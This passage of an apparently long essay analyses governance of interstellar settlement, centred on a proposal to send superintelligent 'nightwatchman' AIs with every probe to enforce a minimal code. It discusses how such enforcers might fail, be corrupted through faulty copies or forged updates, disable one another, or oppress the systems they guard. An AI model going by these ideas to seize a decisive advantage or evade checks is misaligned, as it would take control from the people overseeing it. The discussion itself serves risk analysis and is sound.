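Cirkovic's main moral objection is that if diversity inevitably leads to war, Torres's reasoning would also justify suppressing it on Earth. People here will probably become much more diverse too, through technology and greater freedom. Cirkovic finds such suppression repugnant, and argues that history's worst atrocities came from attempts to impose uniformity. That is a good reason to distrust any singleton that would police beliefs or ways of life. He says in a footnote that much of his argument may apply to Bostrom's singleton too. But the parallel with Earth is imperfect, because courts and police can reach people here, while Torres argues that they could not reach distant settlers. Cirkovic replies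 that enemies on the same planet can also reach each other much more easily.

Finally, he argues that staying at home would be self-defeating if aliens exist. If Torres is right about future weapons, an aggressive species that had spread through space could easily exterminate or enslave people who had stayed on Earth. This is a strong objection to never leaving, but it is a weak objection to waiting a few centuries, because crossing the galaxy takes at least 100,000 years.

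Cirkovic has the better case on wars of conquest, but his reply is less reassuring about a single catastrophic act. He calls the claim that our vacuum is metastable "pure speculation". His calculation of the energy needed to pull a galaxy apart does not apply to vacuum decay, which would release its own energy as it spread.

### Deudney's warnings about settling the Solar System

Distances within the Solar System are too short to offer the same protection. In *Dark Skies* (2020), Deudney argues that settling space is an existential risk. According to *Summary of and thoughts on Dark Skies by Daniel Deudney*, he is especially worried about asteroids, since people who can change an asteroid's course could aim it at Earth. He also warns that Earth could not stop distant colonies from building hostile AI.

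Crawford (2022), in a review of *Dark Skies*, agrees about asteroids. He thinks that if nobody can restrain the settlements, a deliberate strike is almost certainly more likely over the next few centuries than a natural impact that would destroy civilisation. Such natural impacts are extremely rare, so a deliberate strike could still be unlikely.

Many supporters of space settlement see it as insurance against a world tyranny. Deudney thinks it could help to create one. In the 2016 interview, Deudney describes three ways this might happen:

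- A state that controlled the space around Earth with weapons could dominate every other state.
- Huge structures built in orbit for peaceful purposes, such as supplying energy, could also serve as weapons.
- Independent colonies would give Earth an outside enemy, so its people would have to unite and build massive defences in space.

The third is the most relevant to singletons. A world government with no rivals has nobody to arm against, but once other worlds were independent, it would be one power among several, with the usual reasons to demand obedience at home.

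Deudney would therefore give up colonies on Mars and the asteroids, along with large structures in orbit, for at least the next several centuries. He would keep scientific missions and the satellites used to check that countries obey treaties, and he accepts that humanity must leave Earth eventually.

Deudney's critics doubt that restraint would be safer. The review *Dark Skies* (2023), by a self-described adversary of Deudney, finds little support for his prediction that his policies would produce better results. *Summary of and thoughts on Dark Skies by Daniel Deudney* adds that he says too little about the coercion needed to keep everyone on Earth. This gap is serious because enforcing a ban on leaving Earth against every country would require something close to the hierarchy he wants to avoid.

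Crawford would rather bring colonies into a federation from the start. He argues that a world government would need some central power anyway to deal with problems on Earth, so the danger of tyranny exists with or without colonies. He also denies that the Solar System is too big for a federation, because messages can cross it in far less time than they took to cross the thirteen American states in 1787.

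Federation works well around one star, but between stars a vote or a court ruling would take years to arrive. Crawford's argument therefore supports federations within star systems, but different systems would have to rely on looser agreements with each other.

### Races for empty stars

Unowned stars may be a bigger problem than defended ones. If settlers can keep whatever they reach first, each group has a reason to travel faster than its rivals, even when the race uses up much of what they are racing for. Hanson called this "burning the cosmic commons" in 1998.

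Extra speed becomes very expensive close to the speed of light:

| Share of light speed | Time to a star 10 light-years away | Energy of motion, compared with the first row |
|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 20 years | 1 |
| 90 per cent | 11.1 years | 8 |
| 99 per cent | 10.1 years | 39 |
| 99.9 per cent | 10.01 years | 138 |

The last step saves 33 days and takes three and a half times as much energy. The time saved could determine who owns the star, but it is worth almost nothing to civilisation as a whole.

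Forethought is unsure how much a race would waste, which depends heavily on how the probes slow down. Accelerating a 1,000-tonne probe to 99 per cent of the speed of light takes about as much energy as the Sun gives off in 1/700 of a second. Sending one to each of the galaxy's 100 billion stars would use only about four and a half years of the Sun's output, before any losses. If the probes could brake with magnetic sails, the waste would be trivial.

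Rockets would use far more resources. With exhaust at a tenth of the speed of light, stopping a one-tonne payload travelling at 99 per cent of light speed would take about 300 billion tonnes of propellant. Launching that load would use the Sun's entire output for five days. A race between rockets at such speeds could use up much of what the sides were competing for, as could a race in which each side sent enormous numbers of probes.

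Forethought also worries that a race would favour "locust" value systems, whose only goal is to acquire and consume resources. This may matter more than the lost energy, because groups with those values could end up controlling most of the galaxy even if the race wasted little energy.

A treaty could limit launches or divide the stars in advance. Like the safeguards for settlers, it would be easiest to enforce while everyone still lived around the Sun. Nothing can travel much faster than a probe moving at nearly the speed of light, and strong defences might let an illegal settlement keep its star. But the people who launched the probe would still be within reach, and the other parties could fine them or deny them a share of other stars.

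### Contracts and shared defence

Long-distance contracts are easier to break without consequences. Forethought imagines a deal between Earl on Earth and Andy in the Andromeda galaxy. Earl uses some of his resources to make hedonium (matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible), and in return Andy runs digital copies of Earl. From a distance, computers making hedonium might look the same as computers running Earls. Even if Earl could tell the difference, he would learn that Andy had cheated only after about two million years, and Andy would have received everything he was promised in the meantime.

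A simple calculation shows how patient the traders would have to be. Suppose each side values what it receives at b and what it gives at c, and stops for good as soon as it sees the other cheat. The deal might also end for unrelated reasons, with a steady chance r per year. A cheat saves c from the beginning but loses b only after the news has travelled for D years. Honesty pays if

b × e^(−rD) > c.

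If b is twice c, both sides must expect the arrangement to last at least 1.44 times D on average. That is about six years for Proxima Centauri, 144,000 years for two systems at opposite edges of the galaxy and 3.6 million years for Andromeda. Neighbouring systems could therefore enforce agreements by threatening to stop trading, provided each could verify what the other was doing. Very distant partners could trade only goods that the buyer can check on arrival, such as designs or music. Broken contracts would waste resources and opportunities but would not threaten anyone's survival, so preventing them is a poor reason to create a singleton.

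Defence against aliens would be more urgent. Forethought lists it among the public goods that an interstellar civilisation might struggle to fund, and suggests that compulsory taxes might be the best solution. Suppose a shared fleet costs 100 units and is worth 1 unit to each of 1,000 systems. The fleet would be worth ten times its cost in total, but no system would pay for it alone. If it were worth 200 units to one system near the frontier, that system would build it alone, just as a single country would deflect an asteroid.

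The parts of the defence also depend on contributions in different ways. One good telescope could warn every system, while a fleet's strength depends on the systems' total contributions. If the invaders needed to capture only one system as a base, the most weakly defended system would matter most. An alliance could encourage systems to pay by sending ships only to members. A singleton would be necessary for survival only if the aliens could defeat a voluntary alliance but not a civilisation with compulsory taxes. That could happen, but nobody has evidence that such aliens exist.

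### Suffering inside one system

Some harms matter to outsiders even though they never cross a border. A star system's government could torture its inhabitants for millions of years without endangering any other system. Under Olson's principle, that system would be left to deal with this itself, because all the direct harm falls inside it. But the principle assumes that a government considers its inhabitants' interests, and here the victims have no say.

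If one in a million of a civilisation's 100 billion star systems became a place of extreme suffering, there would be 100,000 such systems. If each had ten billion inhabitants, there would be a million billion victims, about 125,000 times the number of people alive today. Their suffering would be one of the worst things that had ever happened, but it would not be an existential risk by the usual definition, because those systems would make up only 0.0001 per cent of the civilisation.

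The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* warns that settling space could vastly increase total suffering if things go wrong, or even if they do not go right enough. This could happen without anyone intending it. The center's *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* includes the spread of wild animals among its scenarios, since settlers who filled new planets with wildlife would also spread hunger, disease and predation. Torres adds the possibility of simulations in which billions of conscious beings suffer.

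Cirkovic objects that Torres counts the bad simulations and ignores the good ones. Cirkovic thinks the value of the good ones would outweigh the suffering even on the most suffering-averse moral theories. He is right that a fair assessment of the whole future has to include both. But some moral theories hold that no amount of happiness elsewhere can make up for extreme suffering. People who reject those theories can still want to help the victims, because happiness around other stars doesn't help someone who is being tortured.

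Outsiders would have few ways to help. They could broadcast criticism, offer refuge to anyone who escaped, or refuse to trade. They could also pay the rulers to stop, but that would encourage other rulers to threaten their own inhabitants to get paid. Force might fail against strong defences. Founders could do more by agreeing on basic protections before the settlers leave, although later generations might abandon those protections.

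Only an authority that no system could escape could guarantee that this never happened, and that authority might itself become cruel. It would reduce the expected number of victims only if its chance of turning cruel everywhere was lower than the share of independent systems that would otherwise turn cruel. Its chance would have to be below one in a million if that was the share, but only below one in ten if a tenth of systems would turn cruel. Nobody knows either the share or the authority's chance. Caplan put the chance of lasting tyranny at 25 per cent if the world's countries unite. Tyranny need not involve suffering on this scale, but his guess suggests that one in a million would be a very hard standard to meet.

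A narrower authority that could prevent extreme cruelty and little else might be safer. Forethought includes preventing such cruelty among the duties of the enforcers it would send with every probe.

### A trigger for universal destruction

A device that could destroy everyone leaves no room for trial and error. Barrett says that a climate treaty must attract wide participation, give its members reasons to comply and require large enough cuts. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 fell short on all three. The United States stayed out, China joined without having to reduce its emissions, and Canada exceeded its emissions limit by more than 30 per cent. A climate treaty can reduce warming even if some countries ignore it, but a treaty against universal destruction fails completely the first time a violation succeeds.

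Much depends on how many stars it would take to build the device. If it took 1,000, and stars were spaced as they are near the Sun, the builders would need to control a region about 80 light-years across. Gathering the resources would take at least decades, and neighbours could watch. A treaty could limit each power to 100 systems, so that at least ten powers would have to conspire. The others would have time to arm, cut off supplies or persuade some of the conspirators to withdraw. Under these conditions, an alliance could contain the danger without a singleton.

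Even if one system could build the device alone, a treaty could prevent some accidents. A laboratory that discovered a danger could warn everyone by radio, although the warning might also help anyone who wanted to cause the disaster. Inspections would help only if the inspectors could stop the work themselves, because outsiders might arrive too late, and after a disaster nobody would be left to punish the builders.

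The difficult cases are star systems that refuse to sign an agreement, leave it later or cheat in secret. To stop all of them, an authority would have to be present in every capable system before the dangerous work began, and be strong enough that the inhabitants could not remove it.

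## Enforcing one rule across light-years

A government based at one star could not do that for the others. Suppose a star system needs 20 years to build a device that would destroy everyone. If police left the Solar System at half the speed of light as soon as they heard that work had begun, they could arrive in time only if the system was within 6.7 light-years. That range includes Alpha Centauri, Barnard's Star and a pair of brown dwarfs, which are too small to shine as stars do.

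Forethought cites Kevin Kohler's observation that past empires held together with communication delays of up to about three months, roughly the time a ship took to sail from England to Australia in the nineteenth century. A radio signal takes about four and a quarter years to reach Proxima Centauri, 17 times as long. An empire that learned late of a lost province could also send an army to retake it, whereas nobody would be left to respond to vacuum decay.

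The police therefore have to be local, although the rule they enforce can be the same everywhere.

### The nightwatchman proposal

In August 2026 Forethought proposed that every probe leaving the Solar System carry a "nightwatchman", a superintelligent AI that would enforce a short universal code on the settlers and otherwise leave them alone. The name comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's term for a state that only enforces contracts, protects property and defends its people. The code would forbid seizing others' resources, destroying the universe, and creating suffering on an astronomical scale.

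A very slow probe, or one that cannot copy itself, could safely leave without a nightwatchman. But the nightwatchmen have to be ready before anyone can launch a probe that could win a race for the stars, or one advanced enough to start a spreading catastrophe. Nobody yet knows how advanced a probe would have to be to start one.

On arrival, the nightwatchman would need enough power that nobody else in the system could defeat it, which Forethought calls a decisive strategic advantage. To keep that advantage, it might have to monitor industrial growth and the creation of new superintelligences. Any new superintelligence would have to share its aims or be unable to interfere with it.

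The nightwatchman would also look for forbidden work. A giant accelerator would be easy to see, but cruelty to digital minds would be much harder to detect, because a computer that runs tortured minds may look the same from outside as one that runs happy minds. The nightwatchman, or a delegate it trusted, would therefore have to audit what computers were doing as well as how big they were.

When the colony wanted to send out probes, the nightwatchman would stop any that did not carry a copy of the nightwatchman or that broke the limits on racing. The copies would do the same at the next star. Copying would have to be extremely accurate, because every copy descended from a faulty one would inherit the error. If the number of settlements doubled with each generation, one corrupted copy among the first thousand would spread its error to about a thousandth of the galaxy, or 100 million systems.

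Two further jobs are optional. People could ask the nightwatchmen to enforce contracts between star systems. For example, a nightwatchman in Andromeda could check that Andy really was running copies of Earl. The nightwatchmen might also collect taxes for public goods such as defence against aliens.

Forethought asks for 100 per cent reliability, but explains in a footnote that the expected number of failures, across all civilisations and the whole future, should be far below one. If "far below one" means a hundredth, and there are 100 billion systems, each nightwatchman's chance of ever failing must be below one in ten trillion. Ord arrived at the same figure for a single century, so Forethought's standard, which covers the whole future, is much stricter. Forethought accepts that nobody could meet it today, but hopes that backups, error correction and formally verified software (programs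 mathematically proven to meet their specification) might eventually make it achievable.

#### Changing the code

Nightwatchmen would accept new rules from "legitimate authorities". If everyone voted for another prohibition, all the nightwatchmen would adopt it, and anyone who found a new way to destroy the universe could alert them all. Both processes would be slow. In a galaxy 100,000 light-years across, with votes counted at the centre, a proposal sent from there would take 50,000 years to reach the edge. The last votes would take another 50,000 years to come back, and the result 50,000 more to go out. Systems near the centre would live under the new rule for tens of thousands of years before the edge heard about it.

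Updates would also have to be impossible to forge, since whoever could send a false one would command every nightwatchman it reached. Eventually the expansion of the universe would cut distant settlements off from updates. Forethought does not expect to need updates about physical dangers, because it thinks scientists will understand those dangers very well before anybody leaves.

#### Switching off

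The nightwatchmen could switch themselves off once people had settled every system within reach and, ideally, the galaxies had drifted too far apart to affect one another. A disaster in one galaxy could then never spread to the rest. Forethought suggests that the vast majority of people might live in this "twilight", and only a small fraction under surveillance. That fraction would be smaller still if civilisation lay dormant for billions of years in between.

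Forethought admits that switching off would end the protection against extreme suffering. Switching off would also expose the star systems within each galaxy to dangers from one another, and this is a bigger problem than the proposal allows for. If each of 100 billion systems had a one-in-a-billion chance of starting vacuum decay per century, the first bubble would appear after about a year on average. The twilight would be long only if such dangers turned out to be impossible or the people in each galaxy had another way to prevent them.

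### Stone, Ord and the AI 2040 supplement

Stone had already set out six requirements for any system of government that could prevent spreading catastrophes. The nightwatchmen would meet most of them, at least on paper:

| Stone's requirement | The nightwatchman's answer |
|---|---|
| It spreads ahead of civilisation, or at least with it | One travels on every probe |
| Nobody can overthrow, manipulate, sidestep or avoid it | It stays stronger than everyone else in its system |
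| It knows every route to a spreading catastrophe or astronomical suffering | Settlers wait until science is nearly complete, and updates cover the rest |
| It can observe any activity that might lead there | It audits industry and computing |
| It has the power to stop anyone | It stays stronger than everyone else in its system |
| It identifies new alien civilisations, and joins or works with them | Nothing equivalent, except perhaps taxes for defence |

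Stone says the three requirements of knowledge, observation and power basically describe God. Knowledge looks the hardest, because nobody can check that a list of dangers is complete. Stone would not claim to have named more than half of the dangers that could end a galactic civilisation, and compares identifying them to asking an ancient Roman how AI might cause a collapse. A nightwatchman could guard against unknown dangers by banning every experiment that creates conditions never found in nature, but this would also ban a great deal of harmless physics.

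Stone also raises the possibility of a "back door" that would let somebody destroy everything if the government failed to prevent astronomical suffering, because Stone thinks permanent, inescapable suffering would be worse than extinction. But a hostile or mistaken group would look for such a back door, and it would break the requirement that nobody can get around the system.

Toby Ord, in his reply to Stone, says he has long felt that humanity would want to bind all its settlements to a common constitution. It would rule out hostile acts between settlements, the preparation of advanced weapons for such acts, and improper seizures of new territory. Ord does not specify who would enforce it. Such a constitution is also better suited to preventing aggression than accidents. Preventing accidents requires judging whether a well-meant experiment is safe, so an enforcer would need to understand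 physics better than the people it supervised.

The nightwatchman idea comes from the space governance supplement to *AI 2040*, a scenario in which a treaty between the United States and China would delay superintelligence. As Forethought notes, the supplement mentions the idea only in passing, as a way to stop colonies from seizing resources that belong to others. The supplement is mostly about how to divide resources. According to *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality*, it raises the possibility of distributing them in stages, with a tenth now, a tenth in a century, a tenth in a millennium and so on. The scenario also forbids slavery and torture everywhere, though according to the supplement, a superintelligence might need to think about how to define them precisely.

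The scenario includes a similar arrangement on Earth, which Astral Codex Ten explains. Around 2040, people give control of a "sovereignty layer" to AIs they are very certain are aligned, while human governments keep control of policy. A president would still make day-to-day decisions, but an AI would refuse an order to launch nuclear missiles for no reason. A nightwatchman would have the same kind of veto over an entire star system.

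### Many enforcers, one singleton

The nightwatchmen would have enough power to meet Bostrom's definition of a singleton. Nobody could remove them, they would control who could claim new territory, and they might collect taxes.

The definition of a singleton also requires a single agency. The nightwatchmen less obviously meet this requirement, since consulting even the nearest colleague would take each of them at least several years. But Bostrom counts a self-enforcing moral code as a singleton if it coordinates what a whole society does, even though such a code has no central location. Bostrom (1998) wrote that the idea has more to do with "global efficiency" than with unity of mind, and gave a wasteful race to colonise space as an example of something incompatible with a singleton. Nightwatchmen would prevent such a race, among other things. They form a singleton as long as they all enforce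 the same code and no aliens within reach can challenge them.

The nightwatchmen would stop being a singleton if their code split into versions that conflicted on something important. After the galaxies lost contact, the nightwatchmen in each would form a separate singleton, which Bostrom's definition allows. A weaker version that blocked only universal destruction, and left territory and taxes alone, might not meet the definition. It would still be strong enough to take over everything else if its programming changed.

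The need for a singleton therefore remains, and local enforcement is a way to build one without a central seat of government. This has a real advantage, since a usurper would have no such seat to seize, although control over updates would come close to being one. It also means that people with a complaint about the machine enforcing the rule would have nobody else nearby to appeal to.

### Lock-in, surveillance and abuse

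Forethought lists lock-in among the plan's most important drawbacks. A code that is too broad and too hard to change could end moral progress, while one that is too narrow or too easy to change would let rogue groups exploit its wording or rewrite it. Forethought says we should be glad that no past government could make its laws permanent. It still argues that people should settle on a final code only after careful reflection, if ever, and that alternatives such as filling the universe with hedonium or letting a wise AI make every important decision would lock in more. The nightwatchmen may be close to the minimum lock-in that prevents catastrophe.

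That is a good reply to people who favour those alternatives, but only if the careful reflection takes place. *Carving up the future* warns that the groups in power as AI takes off may negotiate terms for the long-term future very quickly, with poor knowledge of the facts and outdated moral ideas.

One safeguard is an expiry date. *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* recommends that major new institutions lapse unless their members renew them, and gives the example of Intelsat, the American-led project that built the first global network of communications satellites. Its founders began with interim agreements, whose temporary status helped persuade other countries to join. After five years they started negotiating permanent agreements, which came into force four years later. An expiry date would suit the rules on taxes and territory, because people could survive a lapse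 in them. It would be dangerous for the ban on universal destruction, because a star system that lost radio contact would also lose the ban's protection.

A nightwatchman would need extensive surveillance to detect attempts to build superweapons, launch spacecraft and disable the nightwatchman itself. Forethought thinks it might have to watch every large industrial facility, but hopes that nobody would have to wear anything like Bostrom's freedom tags. Forethought suggests matching the strictness of surveillance to the stakes. A few people could get away with evading galactic taxes, but the watch for vacuum decay would have to be almost perfect. Ordinary people's privacy would depend on whether the laws of physics allow somebody to build a dangerous machine in a workshop, because if so, the nightwatchman would have to watch workshops as well as heavy industry.

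Forethought accepts that some people would find life under a nightwatchman less worth living, however lightly it governed. It also says nobody should trust any present government with this power, because tools for finding terrorists can also be used to find dissidents. The plan relies on AI that provably cannot do anything beyond its assigned job, and Forethought says it would probably oppose the plan without strong guarantees of that.

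A guarantee of this kind can only be as good as the specification behind it. Software engineers can prove that a program meets its specification, but not that the specification expresses what people meant. It is fairly easy to specify "Let no probe leave without a copy" exactly, but harder to specify "Prevent astronomical suffering", and a nightwatchman that misunderstood the second rule might force billions of contented people to change how they live. The guarantees would therefore be weaker for the moral rule than for the physical prohibitions.

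Caplan worried that a worldwide tyranny would leave no free country for comparison. The nightwatchmen would lessen this problem, because the societies under them could differ freely. But if the nightwatchmen themselves became oppressive, every system would have one, so there would be none without a nightwatchman to compare against.

### Identical or varied designs

If the nightwatchmen were identical, one bug could ruin everything, because each would be stronger than the people it guarded. Different designs would be unlikely to share a bug. But with more designs, it is more likely that at least one is faulty, and that one could let its system destroy the others.

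The best number depends on how the designs tend to fail. A harmful flaw makes a nightwatchman ruin the systems it guards, and a lax flaw makes it miss somebody who is about to destroy everyone. Suppose each design independently has a 1 per cent chance of a harmful flaw and a 0.1 per cent chance of a lax one. Civilisation ends if every design is harmful or any design is lax:

| Number of designs | All are harmful | At least one is lax | Total |
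|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 per cent | 0.1 per cent | 1.1 per cent |
| 2 | 0.01 per cent | 0.2 per cent | 0.21 per cent |
| 3 | 0.0001 per cent | 0.3 per cent | 0.3 per cent |
| 10 | Practically zero | 1 per cent | 1 per cent |

This is Ord's model of total risk with designs in place of planets. Two designs are safest, and most of the benefit comes from simply having a second one. The drawback is a 2 per cent chance that at least one is harmful and ruins half the systems or more. The model assumes that harmful flaws are ten times as common as lax ones. If the reverse were true, a single design would be safest.

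The table applies only if the designs are independent, and they would not be fully independent because they would all enforce the same code of rules. Varying the designs protects against engineering mistakes, but a mistake in the rules would affect every design.

Each system could instead have two designs that watch each other. Forethought quotes a comment by Avi Parrack, who suggests that the enforcer might be several mechanisms rather than one mind. If either design could stop a dangerous project, and each could restrain the other, disaster would require both to fail in the same system. With the chances above, the total chance of disaster would fall to about 0.01 per cent. Keeping the two evenly matched would be difficult. If one got ahead, it could disable the other, and a fight between them might destroy the colony.

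### When enforcement lowers the total risk

Enforcers are worth having, as far as survival goes, only if they prevent more danger than they add. Let n be the number of star systems and g the chance per century that any one of them would start a spreading catastrophe if nobody stopped it. Let s be the share of those catastrophes that the enforcers prevent, and F the chance per century that the enforcers themselves fail catastrophically. When all the chances are small, enforcement lowers the total risk if

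s × n × g > F.

Take a million systems at one in a billion each. Without enforcers, the risk per century is

1,000,000 × 1/1,000,000,000 = 1/1,000,

or 0.1 per cent. Perfect enforcers would be worth having only if their own chance of catastrophic failure was below one in a thousand per century. If they stopped nine catastrophes out of ten, the limit would be 0.09 per cent:

| Enforcers' own chance of catastrophe | Catastrophes they miss | Total, compared with 0.1 per cent without them |
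|---|---|---|
| 0.01 per cent | 0.01 per cent | 0.02 per cent |
| 0.09 per cent | 0.01 per cent | 0.1 per cent |
| 0.2 per cent | 0.01 per cent | 0.21 per cent |

The limit rises with the size of the civilisation, from one in a million for 1,000 systems to one in a hundred for ten million. This is a problem for the plan because the enforcers have to go out with the first probes, when there are few systems and little danger to remove. Unless they were extremely reliable, they would make civilisation less safe at first and would make up for that only after it had grown.

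If nightwatchmen fail one at a time, their failures also add up across the systems. Suppose each has a chance f per century of starting a spreading catastrophe itself. The number of systems then cancels out, and enforcement helps only if f is smaller than s × g, meaning that each nightwatchman adds less risk than it removes.

The risk of launching probes with a disastrous code is taken once, whereas the risk from unpoliced settlements recurs every century. If the settlements' combined risk is 0.1 per cent per century, a civilisation of a million systems takes about 5,100 years to build up a 5 per cent chance of destruction. A 5 per cent chance of launching with a disastrous code would therefore be worth accepting only for a civilisation that expected to last longer than that.

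All this assumes that spreading catastrophes are possible. If they are not, g is zero and the enforcers can only do harm. *Destroying the universe* estimated a 25 per cent chance that people will ever be able to trigger vacuum decay. If that estimate were right and vacuum decay were the only spreading danger, enforcers with more than a 25 per cent chance of disastrous failure would never be worth having, however long civilisation lasted.

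### Before the first departure

Forethought thinks it would be imprudent to send probes first and nightwatchmen later, because a rogue system might outrun or overpower a nightwatchman that arrived late. Stone similarly argues that people could now ensure that no future star system becomes stronger than the authority above it, but would lose that advantage if settlers left soon and drifted away from any common government.

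Stone adds that an early launch might not be final, since later ships could overtake it. To reach a star D light-years away first, a follower at speed v₂ can leave up to

D/v₁ − D/v₂

years after a first ship at speed v₁, with both speeds measured as fractions of the speed of light. For a star ten light-years away:

| First ship | Follower | Longest head start the follower can overcome |
|---|---|---|
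| 0.5 per cent of light speed | 50 per cent | 1,980 years |
| 10 per cent | 50 per cent | 80 years |
| 50 per cent | 90 per cent | 8.9 years |
| 90 per cent | 99 per cent | 1 year |
| 99 per cent | 99.9 per cent | 33 days |

It would therefore be easy to catch a worldship full of settlers, but almost impossible to catch a fast probe. Stone also doubts that the first settlers would hurry on to the next star, so there would be time to reach them and invite them to accept the common government. They might refuse, and Stone dislikes pressuring them and thinks a star system might be able to defend itself for a while. A follower that arrived first could at least have its nightwatchman in place when the settlers arrived, though they would not have agreed to one before leaving home.

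Metaculus forecasters, whom Stone cited in 2025, gave a median launch date of 2248 for the first crewed interstellar mission and a one in four chance of launch by 2116. The date that matters may be earlier, because a self-replicating probe needs no crew and could leave much sooner.

#### The case for waiting

Forethought would consider delaying settlement until technology is nearly mature, so that people know which dangers the nightwatchmen must prevent. Stone recommends a "long reflection" before anybody leaves, partly to find a less authoritarian solution. The philosopher Caleb Peppiatt argues in *The Case Against the Stars* (2026) that nobody should begin effectively irreversible colonisation until people have demonstrated robust ways to limit the suffering it could cause. His argument also covers probes that seed other planets with microbes, which could lead to billions of years of animal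 suffering even if no people settle there.

Waiting would put very little territory out of reach. The part of the universe that people could ever reach has a radius of about 17 billion light-years and shrinks by about one light-year a year. A delay of 1,000 years would reduce its volume by less than one part in five million.

The larger drawback is that everyone would spend those 1,000 years around one star. If the risk of extinction at home were 1 per cent per century, the chance of dying out during the delay would be nearly 10 per cent. Waiting adds little risk only if a civilisation has already made its home safe. Otherwise it might do better to settle one or two nearby systems under close supervision. A second independent settlement would cut the risk of losing everyone to local disasters from 1 per cent per century to 0.01 per cent.

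Aliens are another reason not to wait too long. Stone thinks that once a reliable system of government exists, people should probably spread it as fast as possible, before independent civilisations appear elsewhere. This argument does not justify leaving before the system is ready.

Releasing resources in stages, as the AI 2040 supplement suggests, would be a compromise. *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* argues that people could correct mistakes between rounds, and proposes allocating everything within 1,000 light-years first. This would help more with unfair shares than with catastrophes that spread, because more than ten million stars lie within that distance. If each settled system had a one-in-a-billion chance per century of starting such a catastrophe, ten million systems would carry a combined risk of about 1 per cent per century, and corrections might take 1,000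 years to reach the outermost ones.

A trial inside the Solar System would be safer. Suppose 1,000 space habitats, each with its own nightwatchman, ran for 1,000 years without a failure. Those 10,000 habitat-centuries would give 95 per cent confidence that the chance of failure was below about 3 in 10,000 per habitat per century. Testing alone would need three billion habitat-centuries without a failure to show that the chance was below one in a billion, so most of the confidence would have to come from proofs about the design.
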